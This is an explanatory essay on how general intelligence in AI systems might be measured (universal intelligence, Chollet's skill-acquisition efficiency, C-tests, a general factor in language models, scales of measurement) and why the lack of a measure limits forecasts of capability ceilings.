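# Measuring general intelligence in AI systems, and why the lack of a measure limits forecasts of capability ceilings

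## What a forecast of an AI capability ceiling needs

A capability ceiling is the highest capability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can reach under a stated limit, such as a fixed amount of computation. Capability means what a system can do on a stated range of tasks, as distinct from any score used to report it. General intelligence is the supposed single property behind performance across many different tasks, including new ones. Researchers have no agreed measure of how much general intelligence a system gets from a given amount of computation, which affects every forecast of how capable AI can become.

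A forecaster of ceilings has to estimate how capable an AI system could be with a given amount of computation, or compute, and the best algorithms anyone could find. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) divide the problem into forecasting how much compute will exist at a given time and how that compute will translate into capabilities. They consider the supply of compute fairly tractable, because it has grown steadily for a decade or longer. The translation is much harder to forecast, and the forecast depends heavily on it. If capability grows in proportion to compute, exponential growth in compute will make capability grow exponentially too. But progress will be slow if every equal step in capability takes ten times more compute than the last. They conclude that nobody can reliably forecast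 today where the ceiling will lie.

### How developers build and run a language model

Most of the systems in these forecasts are large language models, programs that take in text and continue it. A model is a fixed mathematical design with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and gives "chocolate" some probability. The error on this token is the negative natural logarithm of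 that probability, which is about 0.7 if the probability is one half and about 2.3 if it is one tenth. The model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average error over a large body of text that it has not trained on, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use many methods, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large corpus.

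The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts (for instance, by running the code the model wrote), and training adjusts the parameters to favour the kind of output that scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that Anthropic's models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure any of this learning.

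Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from scaling up pretraining by a factor of a million, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues report, the stages after general pretraining had begun to match and overtake it in compute use.

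Running the finished model is called inference. Current models usually produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer. A developer can also have a model draft several answers and pick one, or connect it to a search engine or a code interpreter. The software that manages all this is called the harness. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge. More reasoning during inference can improve a model's results without changing its parameters, so the same model's capability can vary with how much computation its user pays for.

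### Counting the computation

Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as addition or multiplication, on numbers in floating-point form, the format computers use to store approximate decimals. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to make a model, and inference compute is the number used each time the model is run.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from Twitter that this count includes reinforcement learning. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a specified speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, the figure Epoch AI uses to compare chips in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that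 speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand would need about two months. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time moving data.

### Benchmarks and scaling laws

The basic tool for measuring capability is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The newsletter Understanding AI traces its history. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 reached 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Scores then rose slowly, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, before companies stopped reporting them. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score much above 93% is impossible.

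Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A forecaster who read the flattening of MMLU scores as a slowdown in AI would have mistaken the limit of the test for a limit on what models can do.

Pretraining loss has no top mark for results to crowd near, and it changes with scale in a regular way. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that gives the loss as a function of model size, the amount of data or training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining error that scaling can remove. A developer can therefore train a few small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. Genewein and colleagues describe such laws as highly predictive over a limited range, and note cases where the simple versions break down. A scaling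 law also applies only to the family of methods used in the runs it was fitted to, so it gives no information about a training method that nobody has tried yet.

### Effective compute

Methods improve, which has much the same effect as adding hardware. A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less compute to reach the same level of capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this with an estimated gain of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

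*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new training method A′ over an old method A. If A′ uses C/f(C) operations to match the performance that A reaches with C operations, the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10^24 FLOP and the new one gets the same result with 10^23, the gain is 10. The gain is written as a function of C because it can differ between small training runs and large ones.

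Effective compute is the training compute used, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference methods counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Genewein and colleagues estimate the whole field's yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying gains of about 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and they round the product down to ten. A decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

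This quantity is convenient for forecasters because it puts hardware and ideas on one scale, but the phrase "matches the performance" depends on a judgement about capability. Two methods that predict text equally well may differ at writing software, in which case the gain differs between the two tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats algorithmic progress both as less compute for a fixed capability and as more capability for fixed compute. Either way, the researcher must first be able to tell whether two systems are equally capable, or how much more capable one is. Forecasts of AI progress often make a further assumption. One reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* assumes outright that more effective compute means more intelligence.

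### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who disagree about whether AI is nearing its ceiling are often talking about different limits.

One kind of ceiling is the plateau of a single method, which developers keep scaling for smaller and smaller gains. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, as a case where repeated self-improvement had diminishing returns. Pretraining looked for a while like another case. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

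The flat stretch was not a ceiling on AI, because capability rose throughout it and pretraining later picked up again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the data as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and from training done after pretraining. The evidence has weaknesses. The sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Even a real plateau would have applied only to one company's use of one method.

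A different limit, the fixed-compute ceiling, is the most that any algorithm, including those not yet invented, could do with a fixed amount of compute. Mathematicians know where this ceiling lies for some narrow problems. For example, no method that sorts 1,000 items by comparing them two at a time can guarantee success in fewer than 8,530 comparisons, because fewer could not distinguish all the possible starting orders. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977, so a better comparison method could reduce the worst case by at most about 5%.

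For general capability, the nearest equivalent is a less exact example from biology. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 FLOP. If that is right, and if one ignores the head start that evolution gives a newborn brain, then at least one way of learning turns 10^24 FLOP into the abilities of an adult human. The ceiling for that budget would then be at least adult human ability, and it may be far higher. Forethought points out that people spend little of their lives in focused study, and that evolution found the brain's design by blind search, under biological constraints that a computer doesn't share. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also think the upper bound on algorithmic efficiency is probably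 far beyond the brain. These are reasonable arguments that the ceiling is above the human example, but they don't establish how far above.

The last limit is physics, which restricts how much computation is possible. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and at room temperature it allows roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumes about ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, which gives a maximum of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 achieved about 10^13. On these figures, conventional computing could become at most about three million times more energy-efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed that limit.

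Physical limits of this kind are firmer than any trend line, but they limit the number of operations and don't show what those operations could accomplish. After listing the speed of light, Landauer's principle and several other limits, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from them whether an advanced AI could, for example, simulate a full human brain or "cure" ageing. To get from a maximum number of operations to a maximum capability, a forecaster needs to know the fixed-compute ceiling at that number.

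Finding a capability ceiling requires a measure of capability, a measure of resources and a curve that relates them. Without a measure of capability, "how capable?" has no definite answer. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, compares this to saying "it moved 5" without specifying metres or feet. The measure of resources defines what the budget includes. The curve shows the least compute that any possible algorithm would need to reach each level of capability, and therefore the highest capability possible within each budget.

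## Definitions of general intelligence and how they treat cost

Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of general intelligence, which differ in whether anyone can measure intelligence as they define it and in how they treat computation. Two imaginary machines illustrate these differences.

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by finding each message in a giant lookup table and giving the reply written beside it. Nobody could build the table, because there are more than 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters, even using just 26 letters and a space, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. But if the table existed, each answer would take very little computation.

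The other machine is an exhaustive search, a short program that tries every possible program until it finds one that solves the problem. It needs hardly any storage or training data, but an enormous amount of computation. If the solution is 200 bits long, for example, there are about 10^60 candidates of that length.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and a numerical reward. Chess is an environment that could give a reward for winning. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

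Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward has an upper limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

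The weighting applies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. It gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because Deep Blue can only play chess, and it ranks a crude program that learns which actions tend to bring rewards above Deep Blue.

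Nobody can calculate Υ, however. Finding K(μ) would require knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can identify all the programs that run forever. Finding a short description of μ shows only that K(μ) is no greater than the description's length. A tester could average results over a sample of environments, but Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test is not straightforward.

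K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. This hardly matters when descriptions are long, but K is an exponent in Υ, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the weighting. Their example uses AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter that has the highest possible universal intelligence under the original weighting. They imagine an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then construct a weighting that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight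 and divides the rest among all environments in the original proportions. This weighting is still legitimate because every environment keeps some weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a weighting that brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

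Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine would still leave the choice of standard arbitrary.

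The weighting has other critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) objects that easy problems count for more than hard ones, when a tester would usually want hard problems to count at least as much. This is a serious drawback for studying capability ceilings, since the hardest tasks barely affect the score.

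Legg and Hutter deliberately left the amount of computation an agent uses out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them, and that if some new kind of computer removed those limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that we would not call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate matter, and describe finding the algorithms with the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI. Separating the two would help forecasters, but no one can calculate Υ.

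Both imaginary machines can do extremely well on this definition. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table, provided it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter prove that, in a version of the measure that gives distant rewards less weight, a finite table of AIXI's early actions can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score. AIXI itself resembles the exhaustive search, because it considers every environment consistent with its experience and every possible future, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Even if K were computable, this would take an impractical amount of computation, but Υ has no term for the time an agent spends choosing.

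### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects skill as a measure of intelligence. Developers can produce almost any level of skill at a known task by writing enough knowledge into a program or by giving it unlimited training data, and neither makes the program better at unfamiliar tasks. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some subscripts, his formula is

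I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)], where the sum runs over curricula C.

Here θ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on reaching it. A curriculum C is one possible course of practice that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. P, for priors, is the share of the solution the system contains before practice. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives during practice, divided by the length of the shortest solution.

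Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the fraction of the test solution that one would still have to supply, given the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice tasks and the system as it was before training. If that program also passes the test, GD is 0 and the task contributes nothing to the score.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.8, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, which makes it half as intelligent on this task.

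P, E and GD all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so the formula has the same computability problem as Υ. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing systems with similar priors, on a stated range of tasks, at a fixed level of skill. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he thinks the range should be human tasks, because he doubts that intelligence means anything apart from a range of application.

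His practical substitute was ARC, the first of the benchmarks now known as ARC-AGI. It had 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three examples of a grid and its transformed version, works out the rule, and has three attempts to draw the answer for a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet believes people have from birth or soon after, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. He acknowledged that ARC did not quantify generalisation difficulty, and that nobody had yet shown its results predict performance elsewhere. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

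Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for using more information, but not for using more computation. Two systems that start with the same knowledge and learn the same skill from the same examples score equally, even if one performs a million times more arithmetic. Chollet lists time, energy, and the computation used to learn and exercise a skill as things other definitions could include. He explains that he chose information because he thought it was the most useful guide for research at the time.

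Efficiency in data and efficiency in computation can be very different. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of games against itself. The post assumes, very generously, that a professional player has practised for 23 years, and concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Years of play only roughly approximate Chollet's E, which counts relevant new information and excludes repetition that teaches nothing new. They also don't measure how many operations either learner used, since the amount of computation needed to simulate a year of play can vary widely.

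Chollet's definition handles the lookup table well. If a programmer fills in the table, the system contains the solution before practice begins, so GD and the score are both zero. Chollet also discusses a version that learns by storing the situations it encounters and reusing the action from the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but GD would again be close to zero because its practice would have covered nearly every situation in the test.

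The exhaustive search is a harder case for the formula. Chollet does not expect the shortest program that fits a few examples to work on new ones, so the search would need a better rule for choosing among candidate programs. With such a rule, it could learn difficult tasks from very little information and score very highly, however long it ran. Chollet's own sketch of a program to solve ARC is a search of this general kind, which generates candidate programs in a specially designed language and keeps the most promising. A practical solver would have to narrow the search, but doing so would not raise its score under the formula.

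### Tests that count computation

Some definitions mention scarce resources in words. One by the AI researcher Pei Wang, which CeSIA quotes, describes intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. This recognises the issue but gives no way to put a number on it. A quantity called Kt complexity, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973, does. It adds running time to Kolmogorov complexity:

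Kt(x) = the smallest value of [l(p) + log₂ τ(p)] over all programs p that output x.

Here l(p) is the length of the program in bits and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes. The logarithm comes from a method called universal search, which runs many programs in parallel and gives more time to the short ones. If program p produces the solution, the search will find it within roughly 2^l(p) × τ(p) steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is l(p) + log₂ τ(p). For example, a 20-bit program that runs for about a thousand steps and a 10-bit program that runs for about a million both have a total of about 30 bits, so universal search would need around a billion steps to find either. Kt is computable because the search can abandon any program that has already run too long to have the lowest total.

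In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to build the C-test, in which people or machines continue a sequence of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a difficulty of 14 and continues with d. The score adds up the proportion of correct answers at each level of difficulty, and the tester can give harder levels more weight. People did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, and their results correlated with their IQ test scores. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that, as far as they knew, no other formal definition had produced a usable test.

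The test also excludes sequences with more than one reasonable answer. For example, after a, b, b, c, c, the rule "the nth letter n times" gives another c, but "one a, then each letter twice" gives d, and the two rules are about equally simple. Excluding such sequences makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine.

Continuing a sequence is a narrow task, and Legg and Hutter criticised the test as passive because the test-taker never acts on anything. In a 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo extends the idea to interactive tasks by basing a task's difficulty on its simplest acceptable solution. A complicated environment can therefore be easy. For example, if every action earns the maximum reward, an agent that does nothing succeeds.

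In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) builds a new C-test that uses a language model as the reference machine and descriptions in ordinary language as programs. For the list "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", a suitable program is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The program's length in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to those words after seeing the list, so more predictable descriptions have fewer bits. The running time is the number of tokens the model processes to follow the description, including its intermediate reasoning.

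This approach lets a weak examiner write problems for a stronger test-taker. The examiner starts with a rule, generates a sequence from it and checks the answer, which is much easier than discovering the rule. Hernández-Orallo gave the resulting test to twelve language models, using a reference model with 14 billion parameters to calculate difficulty. Models did worse on items with higher Kt (rank correlation −0.79). Their estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the strongest model, GPT5Sol, he reports a window of about 190 bits in which the examiner could still certify problems too hard for the model to solve, so the test should take longer to saturate than most benchmarks.

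These tests factor computation into the difficulty of each problem but don't measure how much the test-taker uses. Two models that solve the same items get the same ability score, even if one used a hundred tokens on each and the other used a million. To plot ability against computation, a researcher would have to record each model's use separately.

Kt gives an approximate upper limit on the computation that a problem requires, not the minimum. The limit is based on a search that starts with little idea of where to look, but a trained model may recognise a pattern almost at once. The limit also depends on the reference machine. Using a particular language model instead of an arbitrary abstract computer makes the choice more relevant to human knowledge, but still not unique. A newer reference model might predict different descriptions well and therefore assign different difficulties.

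A lookup table could pass a C-test whose items its builder knew in advance. Generating fresh items guards against this, because the table would then need an entry for every sequence that might come up. A program that lists the answers also has high complexity under Kt, because the list grows with every term, while a rule such as "the odd numbers" stays the same length.

Universal search could in principle solve every item given enough time, because an item's difficulty determines how long the search would take. Each extra bit of difficulty would double that time. In 10^24 steps, the search could reliably solve items up to a difficulty of about 80 bits, but an item of 100 bits would need roughly a million times more steps. A C-test with a fixed limit on computation would therefore expose a weakness of exhaustive search that an untimed test would not.

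### The general factor in people and models

Psychologists have taken a more statistical route. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables that could account for such correlations. In the simplest version,

score on test j = λⱼ × g + a remainder specific to that test,

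with all scores converted to a common scale. The number λⱼ, called the loading, shows how strongly the test is related to g. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in that test that g accounts for. A loading of 0.81 corresponds to about 66%.

Anyone with a table of scores can do this calculation, which is a large advantage over universal intelligence. But the result depends on which tests and test-takers are in the table. Chollet compares g with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and do sit-ups well, so a factor analysis of athletic tests would find a general factor. But this would not mean that a fit person could cope with any physical environment, such as the surface of Venus. Human intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, so g cannot measure how general human intelligence is on an absolute scale.

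Several studies have looked for a similar factor in language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early ones. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on HELM, a broad collection of tests, and found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variation that the tests shared, and it correlated with language modelling at 0.43 and with reasoning at 0.51. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation in results. They also found a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

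Later work mostly supports a single dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one in data from the Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking of models. To fit the data well, the analysis also had to allow for correlations that this factor could not explain, such as the one between GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests of knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

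*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, with one component accounting for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. The sample was small, and the study used principal component analysis, a related method that does not separate shared variation from variation specific to one test. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, which was not among the five benchmarks, so a different choice of benchmarks could easily have produced a weaker general component. These studies' percentages are not comparable because the tests, models and methods all differ.

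The correlations seem real, but they have several possible explanations. The most obvious is model size. Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between their comprehension factor and the logarithm of a model's parameter count. If someone tested children aged four to sixteen on vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing a ball, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all three, even if the skills had little else in common. A sample that ranges from small, old models to large, new ones has the same weakness.

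Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train on much of the same public text, so a larger or cleaner collection can improve a model's history, law and chemistry together. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further, claiming that any g in language models comes from correlations in the training data, the models' architecture, their sensitivity to prompts and how they split text into tokens, and has nothing in common with human g. It presents this as a theorem, but the formula doesn't specify how these factors are related, so it gives no reason to believe that they fully explain any g in these models.

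The factor could still be useful even if model size influences it. If extra computation improves many abilities, a good measure of general capability should rise with it. But it is hard to tell one underlying property from many separate abilities that happen to grow together. Comparing models of similar size and training compute would be more informative, because a strong general factor among them could not simply reflect scale. The distinction matters for forecasting capability ceilings because abilities that have risen together under today's methods could reach their limits at different points.

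The general factor does not account for how much computation a model uses. It is calculated from scores alone, so a model that thinks for an hour looks the same as one that answers at once with equal accuracy. A lookup table containing the answers to every benchmark in the study would have the highest possible general factor. Legg and Hutter make the same point about IQ tests, which rely on the test-taker not being just a collection of programs written for common IQ questions. This can be safely assumed of people but not of software.

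An exhaustive search would perform more unevenly. It would eventually succeed where it could check its own answers, as in a programming task with tests supplied. On a multiple-choice history question, it could list the four options but could not recognise the right one, however much computation it had.

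## What kind of number a capability score is

The same arithmetic is not valid for exam marks, C-test results and positions on a general factor, although all three are numbers. Whether a graph of AI capability curves upwards, runs straight or flattens depends on the distances between scores on its vertical axis, so a forecaster needs to know whether equal distances represent equal differences in capability.

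### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure a human sensation such as loudness, and its 19 members never agreed. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) traced the dispute to the word "measurement" and proposed classifying scales by how far one can change their numbers without losing information.

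An ordinal scale only ranks things. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, gives topaz 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. Squaring these numbers to 64, 81 and 100 would lose no information, because a mineral with a higher number would still scratch those with lower numbers. Someone with an ordinal scale of AI capability could say that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the property being measured. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. Changing the unit and moving the zero keeps equal differences equal, but squaring the numbers does not. With an interval scale of capability, one could say that a new model improved on the last by as much as the last improved on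 the one before. It would still be meaningless to call one model twice as good as another, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

A ratio scale also has a true zero, so only its unit can be changed, such as from metres to feet. A plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. Saying that one AI system is "twice as good" as another would require a ratio scale.

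Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he added that their designers try to approximate interval scales. The research organisation Epoch AI makes a stronger claim for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted to results from many benchmarks. It describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, because Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The index is therefore an interval scale at most, and these scores do not show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

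Claims about the pace of progress need a scale with equal intervals. A rate of growth is a difference in score divided by time, so two rates can be compared only if equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* makes such a comparison when it reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. In November, AP (2026) reported, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim also assumes some unit of progress. Outsiders can examine METR's reasoning only in part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

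### From a score to a capability

Some critics of AI progress graphs argue that AI capability has no good vertical axis. One reason they give is that a model that scores zero on a benchmark may still have some of the ability being tested, and a model with full marks may have far more than the test requires. On MMLU, for example, guessing sets the lower limit of the score and faulty questions set the upper limit. Near either limit, a large change in capability can produce almost no change in the score.

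Test designers can move these limits apart, but doing so makes the test less precise. *A benchmark is a sensor* considers a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions all have similar difficulty, the test is very sensitive, but only over a narrow range of capability. Spreading out the difficulties widens the range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results become noisy.

Even on a test with a wider range, equal differences in score may not represent equal differences in capability. Suppose a test has 100 questions, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty, and each new model masters one more level, so scores rise by 10 points each time. If the designer had written 30 questions for level five and fewer for the others, the same model would have gained 30 points by mastering level five, solely because of the designer's choice of questions.

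Answering test questions is also different from the ability that people care about. Words per minute is a ratio scale of typing speed, but someone who types twice as fast is not twice as good at office work. As long as scores tend to rise with real ability, a model with a much higher score is probably better. But nobody knows the curve that relates score to capability, so we can't work out how much better it is.

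Combining many benchmarks gets around the limits of any single test, but researchers still have to assume a curve relating accuracy to capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where a benchmark is too easy or too hard, and smooths the corners into an S-shape. The paper chooses this as the simplest possible framework. It is a sensible starting point, but the equal intervals on the resulting scale come from the assumed shape of the curve.

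In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of a constant level of capability falls. Six of the benchmarks that anchored the scale showed signs that models might have seen the answers during training. Removing these six hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998). But under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, it roughly halved the estimated part of the price fall that came from rising capability. Under the third, the effect was smaller and could have been zero. Zhu concludes that agreement about rankings does not justify claims about the size of differences in capability.

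### Four models on three scales

Scores on an ordinal scale can be replaced by any other numbers that keep the same order. In an invented example, models A, B, C and D come out a year apart and score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on scale X. A model that scores x on scale X scores 2^(x/10) on scale Y and 100 × (1 − 2^(−x/10)) on scale Z. Both formulas give a higher number for a higher x, so all three scales rank the models in the same order.

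| Model | Scale X | Gain | Scale Y | Gain | Scale Z | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | 2 | – | 50 | – |
| B | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 75 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| D | 40 | 10 | 16 | 8 | 93.75 | 6.25 |

D is the best model and A the worst on every scale. Progress is steady on X, but the yearly gain doubles on Y and halves on Z. If these scales are only ordinal, all three graphs contain the same information, so none of the shapes is more correct. The same is true of returns to computation, which models of future AI growth depend on. If each model took ten times more compute to train than the last, a researcher could report constant, increasing or diminishing returns by choosing a different scale.

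In the example, x can rise forever even though scores on Z never reach 100, so a forecaster who treats 100 as a ceiling on capability would be mistaken. A model with 1,000 on X would score very close to 100 on Z. A real ceiling exists if no possible system could rank above a certain level. This definition depends only on order, so it makes sense even on an ordinal scale. Distance to the ceiling has no meaning on such a scale, so a flattening curve is poor evidence that a limit is near.

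Comparisons of averages also change between X, Y and Z. If A and D came from one company and B and C from another, the companies' average scores would tie at 25 on X, but the first company would lead by 9 to 6 on Y and the second by about 81 to 72 on Z. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens's rule was to use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate choice of numbers.

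Many researchers find that rule too strict. Stevens himself accepted that averaging ordinal scores often leads to useful results, although the averages are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who rely on his categories ignore decades of developments in data analysis. These are good reasons not to ban average benchmark scores, but they don't justify claims about acceleration, because acceleration changes between X, Y and Z.

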